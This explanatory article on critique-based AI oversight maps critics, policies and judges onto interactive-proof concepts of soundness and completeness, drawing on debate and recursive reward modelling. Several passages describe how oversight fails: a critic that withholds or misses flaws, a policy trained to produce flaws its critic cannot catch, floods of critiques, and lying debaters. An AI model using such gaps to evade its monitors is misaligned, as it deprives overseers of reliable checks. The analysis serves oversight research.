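# Which side is the prover when AI critique is described as an interactive proof

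## What do prover, verifier, completeness and soundness mean?

Critique-based oversight is a method for checking the work of AI systems when the people who use that work cannot easily check it themselves. One AI system, the policy, produces an output such as code, a summary or an answer to a question. A second, the critic, looks for flaws in that output. A judge, either a person or a trusted model of limited ability, decides whether each alleged flaw is real.

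Researchers often describe AI critique in the language of interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a weak but trusted party can check the claims of a powerful, untrusted one. The powerful party is the prover and the weak party is the verifier. Papers on AI oversight differ on which AI system is the prover, so a flaw that the critic misses counts as a completeness failure in some papers and a soundness failure in others.

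### A function, a critic and a person who runs the code

Suppose a user asks the policy for a function that finds a number in a sorted list, and the policy writes a binary search. The function keeps two positions, low and high, which mark the ends of the part of the list that could still contain the number. It looks at the element halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. It computes the halfway point as (low + high) / 2.

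The critic reports that the function crashes on a list of 1.5 billion elements when the user searches for a number larger than all of them. This report is a critique, a specific alleged flaw stated in a form the judge can check. The judge, here a person with a large enough computer, builds such a list and runs the function. It crashes, so the judge upholds the critique.

The first halfway point is position 749,999,999. The target is further up, so low moves to 750,000,000 while high stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which exceeds the largest value an ordinary Java integer can hold, 2^31 − 1 or 2,147,483,647. The sum therefore wraps round to a negative number, and the function tries to read an element at a negative position.

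Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described how this bug was found in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, after being there for about nine years. The same bug went unnoticed for two decades in a well-known textbook version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested. A person who knows which input to try can confirm the bug in one run.

Critique-based oversight depends on that difference in effort. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats answering a question, criticising the answer and judging the criticism as separate tasks, and states as a key assumption that the criticism is easier to evaluate than the answer. It also defines critiqueability, the task of saying yes or no to whether an answer contains any flaw. A bare "yes" from the critic would not have helped the person with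 the binary search, who would still have been without an input to run.

### Interactive proofs

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the founding definition. An interactive proof concerns a question with a yes-or-no answer. Let S be the set of inputs for which the answer is "yes". The claim under test is that a given input x belongs to S. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

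Two conditions make this exchange a proof system. In the form that Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use, each has its own error rate:

- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it talks to the prover p.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s when it talks to any prover p′ whatever.

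Hammond and Adam-Day also require ε_c + ε_s to be less than 1, which excludes verifiers that learn nothing from the conversation. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts any claim with probability q has ε_c = 1 − q and ε_s = q, which add up to exactly 1. For example, a verifier that accepts every claim has ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1.

Completeness and soundness differ in which provers they cover. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, define both in logical symbols, with completeness beginning "there exists a prover" and soundness beginning "for every prover". Completeness therefore concerns one strategy, the honest one, while soundness also covers lazy provers and provers that use unlimited computing power to deceive.

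Shu and colleagues use an example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are the same graph under different labels, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover, however powerful, is right only half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in twenty independent rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

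If the graphs do differ and the prover deliberately names the wrong one, the verifier rejects a true claim. The proof system still meets both conditions, because completeness applies only to a prover that follows the honest strategy.

Acceptance is therefore evidence for the claim whoever the prover was, but rejection is evidence against it only if the verifier has some reason to think that the prover was able and willing to follow the honest strategy. A rejected claim is unproved but may still be true. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier need not trust the prover or even know its program, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. They also note that their definition emphasizes the "yes" inputs, and that when the answer is "no", the prover has no duty to convince the verifier of that.

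### Certificates, NP and coNP

The simplest proof systems need only one message. In *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, Pratt (1975) describes how the mathematician Frank Cole showed a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is composite (a product of smaller numbers). Cole had needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors, but he convinced his audience within minutes, without speaking, by writing out the multiplication of 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287.

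Cole's factors are a certificate (also called a witness), a short piece of evidence that a limited verifier can check. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has such a certificate. More exactly, there must be a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that x is a "yes" input exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some string w of length at most polynomial in the length of x. For the question "is this number composite?", w is a factor and V does the division.

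Shu and colleagues observe that every NP question has an interactive proof with a single message, in which the prover sends w and the verifier runs V. Both error rates are then zero. If the number is prime, no factor exists, so no prover can make the verifier accept. If the number is composite, the honest prover sends a factor and the verifier accepts. The prover alone must find the factor, and the definition sets no limit on its computing power. A real prover may need years to find one or may never succeed.

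The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate, as every "yes" does in NP. "Is this number prime?" is in coNP because a factor proves that the answer is "no". Cole's demonstration used the same evidence and multiplication to prove a "yes" to the opposite question.

Primes have short certificates too, although showing that a number has no divisor among the smaller numbers greater than 1 seems to require checking them all. Pratt's paper shows that every prime p has a proof of at most about 4 log₂ p lines, and his proof for the prime 474,397,531 takes 23. Primality is therefore in both NP and coNP, and since 2002 there has been an efficient test for it that needs no certificate.

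Other questions may not have short certificates for both answers. One example is whether any setting of the true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A setting that works is a certificate for "yes". Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would cover every "no", and most computer scientists conjecture that there is none, which would mean that NP and coNP are different classes.

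### "This code has a bug" and "this code has no bug"

To claim that the policy's binary search has a bug is to claim that it fails on some input, and any such input is a certificate of the bug. The list in the critique has 1.5 billion elements, but the critic only needs to describe it in a sentence, because the judge's computer can generate the list and run the search on it.

The claim that the function has no bug covers every input. The line that computes the halfway point alone has about 2.3 × 10^18 possible pairs of low and high, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 73 years to try them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra is known for the remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he made an exception for functions with finitely many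 inputs, which a tester can try one by one. The 73 years needed for one line of code suggest that this exception is of little use in practice, and Bloch likewise calls testing every possible input "seldom feasible".

Sometimes there is a shortcut, as there was for primes. One of Bloch's proposed repairs computes the halfway point as low + (high − low) / 2. While the search is running, low is never negative and never greater than high, so adding half the difference to low always gives a number between low and high, and the sum cannot overflow. This short argument replaces 73 years of testing. But nothing guarantees that a correct program has such an argument, or that anyone will find it. An argument can also rest on a false assumption about the world it describes. Bentley's text assumed that the halfway line computes the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true of whole numbers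 in general but false of a computer's integers once they are large enough.

Flaws do not always have certificates either. A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer is a certificate only if the judge can tell what the right answer would have been. Saunders and colleagues discuss another case, in which a model can recognise a poor output but cannot explain to a human what is wrong with it. They compare this to people who know at a glance that a photograph shows a cat but would struggle to say why it is not a dog. So a bug may have a short certificate and the absence of bugs need not have one, though both statements have exceptions.

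A prover can establish more in a longer conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day recall the theorem that interactive proofs with many rounds cover exactly PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so in theory an unlimited prover could convince a verifier that a program has no bug even where no certificate exists. But the theorem applies to questions with an exact mathematical statement, and Hammond and Adam-Day's programming example assumes tasks that nobody can practically translate into a formal specification. For such tasks, a critique that the judge can check in one step is closer to a certificate than to a long interactive proof.

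### Three choices behind every mapping

To describe critique-based oversight as an interactive proof, an author has to choose the claim being tested, the party that argues for it, and the default verdict (what happens to the output if nobody proves anything). These choices also determine which mistakes count as completeness errors and which count as soundness errors.

The claim under test can be "this output is flawed" or "this output is good". Hammond and Adam-Day choose the favourable claim in their programming example. The "yes" inputs are pairs of a specification and code that satisfies it, so a counterexample like the one the critic found in the binary search would be evidence for "no". An author who starts from the critique would more naturally test the claim "this code has a bug", and the same counterexample would then be a certificate for "yes".

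Somebody must then argue for the claim. The critic is the obvious candidate if the claim is that the code has a bug, and the policy that wrote the code is the obvious candidate if the claim is that it works. Other arrangements are possible. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge, and some authors call both of them provers.

By definition, the verifier in an interactive proof rejects a claim that lacks a convincing proof, but the definition doesn't determine what happens to the output. That depends on the oversight scheme, the whole rule that turns critiques and judgments into acceptance or rejection of the output, so the default verdict must be chosen separately. Saunders and colleagues describe a simple form of debate in which a human judges an answer to be good if and only if the critique is not helpful, so an answer passes whenever the critic fails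 to produce a helpful critique. In Hammond and Adam-Day's example, the code fails unless the prover convinces the verifier that it meets the specification. A rule like the first would have kept the binary search in use for all the years in which nobody thought to try a very long list. A rule like the second would have kept it out of use until someone produced a convincing proof, but would also have kept out a correct version whose author had no such proof.

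## Why is a missed flaw a completeness failure for the critic and a soundness failure for the scheme?

A critic that overlooks a bug fails to prove the true claim that the code has a bug, which is a completeness error. If the code is then used because nobody proved it had a bug, the oversight scheme has accepted the false claim that the code is good, which is a soundness error.

### From "x is flawed" to "x is good"

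In the critique game the claim under test is "x is flawed", where x is the policy's output. The critic is the prover and the judge is the verifier. Suppose that the game meets both conditions of a proof system, with error rates ε_c and ε_s:

- Completeness: if x is flawed and the critic follows the honest strategy, the judge upholds a critique with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if x is good, the judge upholds a critique with probability at most ε_s, whatever the critic does.

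The simplest way to turn this game into a decision about the output is to accept x if and only if the judge upholds no critique. The claim under test for the scheme as a whole is then "x is good". The probability that the scheme accepts x is 1 minus the probability that the judge upholds a critique, so the two conditions become:

- If x is flawed and the critic follows the honest strategy, the scheme accepts x with probability at most ε_c.
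- If x is good, the scheme rejects x with probability at most ε_s, whatever the critic does.

When x is flawed, "x is good" is a false claim, and accepting it is a soundness error of the scheme. With an honest critic, this happens at a rate of at most ε_c, the critique game's completeness error rate. When x is good, rejecting it is a completeness error of the scheme, and this happens at a rate of at most ε_s, the critique game's soundness error rate.

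| Output | Judge's decision | Critique game: "x is flawed" | Scheme: "x is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Upholds a critique | True claim accepted (correct) | False claim rejected (correct) |
| Flawed | Upholds none: missed flaw | True claim rejected: completeness error | False claim accepted: soundness error |
| Good | Upholds a critique: false alarm | False claim accepted: soundness error | True claim rejected: completeness error |
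| Good | Upholds none | False claim rejected (correct) | True claim accepted (correct) |

A missed flaw can count as both kinds of failure within one paper. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare language models on mathematical questions whose answers people cannot check in full. They count an answer as correct if no critic produces an objection that the judge upholds. They require the judge to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid objection. They also concede that their approach arguably "trades soundness for completeness", because an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. A missed flaw is a completeness failure when the claim under test is that the answer contains an error, as in the requirement on the judge, and a soundness failure when the claim is that the answer is correct, as in the concession.

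Their requirement is also a little stricter than the table's. Suppose the critic wrongly objects that the binary search with the overflow bug fails on an empty list. If the judge upholds this objection, the scheme rejects a function that has a bug, so the result is correct by the table's standard. Marro and colleagues would count it as an error by the judge, because the objection was invalid.

### Sound verifiers and sound bug-finders

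Researchers who build tools for checking software have had the same trouble with these words for years. In *Soundness and completeness*, Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a tool that looks for dead code, which is code that can never run, and wrongly reports some live code as dead. If the tool is a style checker that warns programmers, the report is a false alarm, and Meyer calls the tool incomplete. If the tool is part of a compiler that deletes dead code, the compiler will delete code the program needs, and Meyer calls the tool unsound.

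His remedy is to decide first which cases are desirable and which are violations. A sound analysis rejects every violation, and a complete one accepts every desirable case. Swapping the labels "desirable" and "violation" therefore also swaps soundness and completeness.

A reader of Meyer's blog objected that he had reversed the definitions, since in logic a system is sound if it proves only true statements. Meyer answered that the two definitions agree. When his analyser passes a program, it "proves" that the program contains no error. Proving only true statements therefore means passing only error-free programs, which is the same as rejecting every program with an error.

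That answer holds only if the analyser is trying to prove programs correct. The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014) points out that a bug-finder instead tries to prove theorems of the form "this program has a bug", so it is sound if all the bugs it reports are real, however many it misses. An abstract on the programme of SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, describes how the meaning of "sound" differs by field. A sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which examines the code without running it, catches all of them.

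On a lecture slide, the computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis sums up the inversion as "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder" and derives it as follows. An analysis is sound for a property P if P is true whenever the analysis claims it, so when P is false, the analysis does not claim P. If not claiming P counts as claiming not-P, then the analysis claims not-P whenever not-P is true, which makes it complete for not-P.

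Whether a missed flaw is also a soundness failure depends on how the scheme treats the critic's failure to prove a flaw. A verifier that cannot prove a program correct has not found a bug, and it becomes a bug-finder only if someone decides to treat its failures as bug reports. Conversely, a scheme that accepts x when the judge upholds no critique treats the critic's failure to prove a flaw as a finding that x is good.

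Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2020) presents a separate formal system for proofs about bugs. In Tony Hoare's older logic, {P} c {Q} means that whenever the program c starts in a state described by P and finishes, it finishes in a state described by Q. O'Hearn's [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state described by Q from some starting state in P. Hoare's statement therefore covers all starting states in P and all the end states they lead to, while O'Hearn's requires only one suitable starting state for each end state in Q.

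Bruni and Gori's lecture slides on both logics, *Program analysis* (2024), use a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 to it any number of times, and raises an error if x is 242. A proof in O'Hearn's logic that the error can happen need only follow the run with exactly 242 additions. A proof that a program never fails must account for every run. It may do this by describing a larger set of states than the program can reach, and some of the errors in that set may be impossible. According to *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, tools that overestimate what a program can do may report false bugs but miss none, while tools that underestimate it report no false bugs but may miss real ones.

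Researchers on O'Hearn's side use "soundness" in the bug-finder's sense. In *Concurrent incorrectness separation logic* (2022), for example, soundness guarantees that detected bugs are true positives.

RacerD, an analyser that Facebook ran on its Android code, looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. It misses some races, so it is unsound by the verifier's standard, but Facebook's developers had fixed over 2,500 races that it found. In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) proved that an idealised version never reports a false race, under certain assumptions about how the code uses locks and conditions. They note that static analysts often call this property completeness, while people who work on testing sometimes call it soundness.

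To get this guarantee, Gorogiannis and colleagues had to modify RacerD to fit their theorem, and the modified tool made roughly 10 to 57 per cent fewer reports on the projects they tried. Facebook's engineers had tried to make RacerD miss fewer races by adding two standard kinds of analysis, but each produced too many false alarms to go into production.

O'Hearn also proved a completeness theorem for his logic. Given an oracle that settles implications between descriptions of states, every true statement in the logic has a proof. But a tool built on the logic may skip some runs of the program to save time. If it skips the run with 242 additions, it will miss the error. The theorem still holds, because it concerns which proofs exist, not which ones a tool looks for.

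### Which critics do the two bounds cover?

Meyer's exchange of names is symmetrical because a program analyser is fixed software that nobody suspects of withholding what it finds. A critic, however, may be lazy or dishonest. In the critique game, the bound on false alarms holds for every critic, but the bound on missed flaws holds only for a critic that follows the honest strategy, which requires being able to find the flaw. Reversing the claim under test does not change which critics each bound covers.

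The scheme's completeness is stronger than the definition requires, and its soundness is weaker. It accepts good outputs with probability at least 1 − ε_s even if the critic tries to block them, but it reliably rejects flawed outputs only if the critic is honest. Calling ε_c the scheme's "soundness error" gives the right number, but readers who know the term from interactive proofs will wrongly assume that the bound holds even when the critic is dishonest.

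The clearest case is a critic that never says anything. It raises no false alarms on good outputs, so the soundness condition of the critique game holds. It proves nothing on flawed outputs, but the completeness condition still holds because it only describes what would have happened with an honest critic. The silent critic therefore violates no theorem about the critique game, yet the scheme accepts every flawed output the policy produces. Meyer observes that completeness is easy to get by accepting every case, and a silent critic gives the scheme this kind of completeness.

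A better judge would not catch a flaw that the critic misses, because the scheme applies the judge's checking procedure V only to the critiques its critic submits. Suppose for simplicity that every flaw has a critique the judge can recognise. Then an answer x is good exactly when V rejects every possible critique w. Saunders and colleagues describe the ideal version of the problem as finding an answer for which no recognisable critique exists. A scheme with one critic finds an answer for which that critic produced no recognisable critique. The two coincide if the critic always finds a valid critique when there is one.

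In the experiment by Marro and colleagues, the model that wrote each question also served as the critic of other models' answers. It declared 1,201 of 1,819 answers correct, and these were accepted without review by a judge, so about two thirds of the results rested on the critic alone. The rules gave the critic an incentive to object, because accepting an answer gave the win to the model that had written that answer. The incentive may well work, but that is an additional assumption about the critic's behaviour and doesn't follow from the soundness of the judge.

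The completeness condition applies to every flawed output, including one that the policy designed to deceive. If the critic is honest and the bound ε_c holds for each flawed output, even a dishonest policy can get a given flawed output accepted with probability at most ε_c. So the scheme can be sound against the policy, but only by relying on the critic. It is hard to tell from an average whether the bound holds for each flawed output.

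### An example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The judge upholds critiques against 85 of the flawed outputs and 18 of the 900 good ones, so the missed-flaw rate is 15 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. The scheme accepts the other 15 flawed outputs and 882 good ones, so 1.7 per cent of the 897 outputs it accepts are flawed.

The figures of 15 per cent and 1.7 per cent describe the same 15 outputs. The first is the chance that a flawed output is accepted, which is the error rate used in the definition of soundness. The second is the chance that an accepted output is flawed, which is what a user would want to know. The second figure also depends on how many flaws the policy produces. If half of the 1,000 outputs were flawed and the critic and judge performed at the same rates, the scheme would accept 75 flawed outputs and 490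 good ones, so 13.3 per cent of the accepted outputs would be flawed.

Meyer's article uses "degree of soundness" for both measures. He first equates it with recall, the share of violations that the analysis catches, which would be 85 per cent here. Later he defines it as the share of passed cases that are desirable, which would be 98.3 per cent (882 of 897). A claim of "98 per cent soundness" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies the measure.

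Now suppose that developers train the policy to get its outputs accepted. Training rewards any flawed output that the critic misses as much as it rewards a good one. The policy may still produce 100 flawed outputs in 1,000, but now all of them have flaws that the critic misses. The scheme then accepts 982 outputs, of which 100, or 10.2 per cent, are flawed.

| Situation | Flawed outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
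|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original policy and critic | 15 | 882 | 1.7% |
| Policy produces only flaws of the missed kind | 100 | 882 | 10.2% |
| Silent critic | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

The critic and the judge are the same in the first two rows, and the false-alarm rate is still 2 per cent. But in the second row, every output the scheme rejects because of the critic is a good one, so the accepted outputs are slightly worse than they would be if the critic stayed silent.

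In a passage they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can produce some good answers but cannot always explain what is wrong with worse ones. They expect that optimising against its critiques would produce outputs that look good to people without being good. Marro and colleagues list a similar risk for their own method, that adversaries might learn to construct errors a limited judge cannot detect.

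The missed-flaw rate can rise from 15 to 100 per cent even if the critic is as honest as before, because the 15 per cent was an average over the flaws that the policy happened to produce, whereas ε_c has to hold for each flawed output separately. At one extreme, the critic has a 15 per cent chance of missing any flaw, whatever its kind, so the policy gains nothing by changing the flaws it produces, and ε_c is 0.15. At the other extreme, the critic always catches 85 of the 100 flaws and never catches the other 15. The average is the same, but no value of ε_c below 1 covers all the flaws. Running the critic several times on the same outputs would help to tell these cases apart, but a single run misses about 15 flaws in both.

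The experience with RacerD is only partly reassuring. Gorogiannis and colleagues write that it is very easy to construct races the tool misses, but that developers had reported few in over a year of use. People may not notice the races a tool misses, so a small number of reports is weak evidence that the tool missed few. Facebook's programmers also presumably weren't trying to get races past the analyser, whereas training might push a policy towards code that its critic cannot fault.

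The number of accepted outputs doesn't reveal the problem either. If a policy produced no flaws, the judge would accept about 980 of its 1,000 outputs, since it would still uphold critiques against 2 per cent of them. For the policy whose flaws are all of the missed kind, the judge accepts 982. Someone who saw the acceptance rate rise from 89.7 per cent to 98 per cent could easily conclude that the policy had improved.

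Marro and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they designed their statistical model. When an answer survives criticism, either the question was easy or the critic missed a real error, and the recorded result is the same. They had considered giving each language model separate scores for writing hard questions and for finding errors, but because of this ambiguity they combined the two abilities into one score.

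A developer could test the critic by planting outputs with known flaws. This would immediately expose a silent critic, but it might not expose the change in the policy, because the critic would still catch most planted flaws of the old kind. Marro and colleagues suggest also using disagreement between critics as evidence. If one model finds a real error in an answer that another model accepted, we learn something about the second model as a critic, however hard the question was.

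### Several critics, one of them honest

With more than one critic, the scheme no longer depends on any particular critic being honest. Suppose k critics examine each output and at least one of them is honest, though nobody needs to know which. The judge considers each critique separately, and the scheme rejects the output if the judge upholds any of them.

The scheme misses a flaw only if the judge upholds no critique from any critic. The honest critic fails to get a critique upheld with probability at most ε_c, so the scheme misses the flaw with probability at most ε_c. The other critics can stay silent or submit nonsense, but they cannot undo a critique that the judge has upheld.

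Extra critics can make false alarms more likely. Each critic, honest or not, has a probability of at most ε_s of getting a critique upheld against a good output. The probability that at least one of k critics succeeds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most kε_s.

Now suppose ε_c = 0.15 and ε_s = 0.02 are true bounds rather than averages. With five critics, the scheme still accepts a given flawed output with probability at most 15 per cent, but the bound on false alarms rises to 10 per cent, or an average of up to 90 of 900 good outputs. If each critic independently succeeds against a good output 2 per cent of the time, the actual rate is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. With fifty critics, the bound reaches 100 per cent, and the rate for independent critics is about 64 per cent.

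Adding honest critics catches more flaws only if they miss different ones. If two honest critics each miss 15 per cent of flaws independently, they would both miss only 2.25 per cent. But two copies of one model may well miss the same flaws. The general bound therefore stays at ε_c, and extra critics may not fix a policy that has come to produce the flaws they all miss.

The calculation also assumes that the judge has time for every critique. If dishonest critics submit hundreds of critiques, the judge may never reach the honest critic's, and the bound on missed flaws fails. The same problem arises with a single critic that may submit many critiques. Such a critic can also keep trying until the judge makes a mistake, so ε_s has to cover all the critiques it submits about an output. Marro and colleagues guard against such "shotgun" critiques by treating an excessive number of claims as grounds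 for rejection, although they saw none in their experiment.

Marro and colleagues use the many-critics rule themselves when they decide which questions to admit. The model that writes a question must also answer it, and the answer has to survive criticism from all seven other models. One upheld critique is enough to exclude the question. If each critic had a false-alarm rate of up to 2 per cent, the rule could exclude up to 14 per cent of sound questions. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, because they can ask for another question, and they allowed up to five attempts.

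Some schemes avoid this drawback altogether. *Verde* (2025) is designed for clients who pay other companies to train or run machine-learning models and want to check the work. It uses refereed delegation, in which a client hires several providers and gets the correct result if at least one is honest, whereas a majority vote would require most of them to be honest. When providers disagree, a referee finds the step at which their computations diverge and re-executes only that step to see who is wrong.

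If the re-execution is exact, a dishonest provider can never win a dispute against an honest one. In the critique game, this means ε_s is zero, so kε_s is also zero however many providers take part. The binary search example comes close to this, because the judge can run the search on the critic's list and see whether it crashes. A judge deciding whether a summary omits something important can't run such a check, so each extra critic may add false alarms.

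## Is the critic the prover's opponent or part of the verifier?

In the critique game, the critic is the prover, because it argues that the output is flawed. Two comparisons between AI oversight and complexity theory instead make the policy the prover. In one, the critic is the policy's opponent in a game, and in the other, it is a tool that the judge consults, which makes it part of the verifier. Both use the polynomial hierarchy, a way of sorting questions that extends NP and coNP.

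### The polynomial hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. Level 0 is P, the questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer without help. Level 1 contains NP, whose questions have the form "is there a w that V accepts?", and coNP, whose questions have the form "does V accept every w?". At level 2, Σ₂P questions have the form "is there an x such that, for all y, V accepts x and y together?". Π₂P questions reverse the order, with "for all" first and "there is" second.

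One question in Σ₂P is whether some circuit with at most 100 gates computes the same function as a given larger circuit. Here x is the smaller circuit and y is an input to both. A single input on which the two differ refutes a proposed circuit, but confirming it requires showing that they agree on every input.

Such a question can also be read as a game in which a player who wants the answer "yes" makes each "there is" choice and an opponent makes each "for all" choice. The answer is "yes" exactly when the player can win however well the opponent plays. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these games can express every problem in PSPACE.

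### Alice's answer and Bob's objection

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. They used the hierarchy to estimate how much such a judge could check. In their analysis, a polynomial-time procedure H replaces the human. It receives a question q and whatever the AI systems have stated, and outputs "yes" or "no". Each extra statement moves the method up one level (∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for all"):

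| Statements by AI systems | Condition for "yes" | Class | Corresponding training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

With no statements, the human answers alone, and supervised learning trains a model to reproduce the human's answers. With one statement, a model finds x and the human only checks it. Irving and colleagues give the example that people can judge a robot's backflip even if they could not control the robot themselves. With two statements, Alice chooses x to make the judge say "yes", and then Bob chooses y to make them say "no".

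In the binary search example, x is Alice's function, y is a list and a target that Bob proposes, and H outputs "yes" if the function handles them correctly. Alice is both the policy and the prover, and the claim being tested favours her. Bob is the critic, but in this account he is not a prover. His choice of y replaces "for all y".

A single objection can take the place of all possible objections only if it is the best one. Write b(q, x) for the objection Bob makes. The judge then evaluates H(q, x, y) only at y = b(q, x). A good answer passes whatever Bob does, but a flawed one is sure to fail only if Bob always finds a successful objection when one exists. Irving and colleagues assume optimal play in their theorem, which states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge with which such play solves it.

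Optimal play can demand a lot of Bob even when he has few options. In another of their examples, Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some large number. She splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. Bob points to the half whose count is false, and they repeat this on that half until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. Bob has only two choices per turn, but Alice can put her whole error into one half, so if Bob guesses, he has to guess right every time. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes twenty turns, and guessing would catch the lie about once in a million debates.

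Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes an analogy and write that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice. They note that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They propose using the same network for both. This equalises general ability, but it does not make finding a flaw as easy as hiding one.

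Another difficulty is that the Bob who stands in for "for all y" may get better or worse during training, while the phrase's meaning in the formula stays fixed. Irving and colleagues worry that once both debaters have become honest, they might forget how to point out lies, so that one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

In a longer debate, a missed objection can also hurt a good answer. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If there is no expedited service but Alice never thinks of the passport, she misses the flaw in Bob's criticism, and the judge rejects Alaska even though Bali is impossible. That is a false alarm. If there is expedited service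 but Bob doesn't think of it, he misses the flaw in Alice's case for Alaska, and the judge accepts a bad answer even though Bali was better.

### The critic as an oracle

Saunders and colleagues also compare training methods with levels of the hierarchy, in an appendix to their paper on self-critiquing models. They place recursive reward modelling, a proposal to train AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems, at level 2. In the two-step version, the critic first learns to write critiques that people accept. The policy then learns to produce outputs in which people find no flaw, even with the critic's help. Saunders and colleagues describe this as giving the verifier access to a trained model analogous to an "NP/co-NP oracle".

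An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind correctly in a single step. Here the judge would show it x and ask whether any y makes H(q, x, y) equal "no". If the oracle answers that no such y exists, the judge accepts x. A debate with a Bob who never misses an objection would lead to the same verdict. This is why both descriptions give the same complexity class, Σ₂P, which is the class of two-turn games and also what NP becomes when the verifier may consult an NP oracle.

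The same appendix also puts two-step debate at level 2. It describes the typical problem at that level as finding an answer with no recognisable critique, which is Irving and colleagues' formula in words. In two-step debate, the human judges only the critique, and the verdict on the output follows automatically, whereas in two-step reward modelling the human reads the critiques and then judges the output itself.

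Suppose the critic misses the overflow bug in the binary search and wrongly objects that the function crashes on an empty list. In two-step debate, the judge dismisses the objection and the function passes. In reward modelling, a person who reads the function alongside the critique may still notice the overflow. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest that debate may be harder to get working at first, because it needs a robust model of which critiques are helpful, whereas a person who can look through several critiques may benefit even if some are poor. But that person may also reject a good function because of their own mistake, or assume a function is fine because no one has raised a serious objection.

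That conclusion would be justified with a real oracle, because an oracle's "no flaw" is as reliable as its "flaw". A critic can certify that there is a flaw by naming a y that the judge can check, but it can't certify that there is none.

The tasks on which Saunders and colleagues trained their models reflect this difference. Their critiqueability task matches what an oracle does, since the model only answers yes or no. In their critique task, the model has to produce a critique even if the answer is perfect, so a separate critiqueability score is needed to decide whether to request one. Like an oracle's reply, the score can indicate either that the answer is open to critique or that it isn't, but it gives the judge no evidence for either.

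An interactive proof is defined with a verifier that is weak but trusted. Making the critic part of the verifier also makes the verifier powerful, but only as trustworthy as the critic. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both answers and critiques, so they expected the critic to detect any mistake that the policy could detect. Irving and colleagues similarly used one network for both debaters. Using the same model for both roles does not address mistakes that the model fails to detect, or those that it detects but does not report.

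The same question of trust applies to the opponent in a debate. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes one of two powerful models is truthful, so the verifier has a powerful model on its side. They argue that oversight matters most when we do not know whether we can trust any model.

Their alternative uses a single untrusted prover. The verifier can return the prover to an earlier saved state, so its answers cannot depend on the other questions it has been asked. The method applies to computations that consult a black box, such as a human's judgement or a database, at many points. The prover works out all the black box's answers but does not send them. The verifier asks for only a small sample, returning the prover to the saved state before each request, and checks those answers against the black box. In one test, the verifier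 consulted the black box about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations.

This works only if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. A check that a program handles every input correctly is not robust, because one failure among a billion inputs changes the result from "no bug" to "bug". A small random sample would almost certainly miss that failure, so somebody would still have to look for it.

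### Which claim has the certificate?

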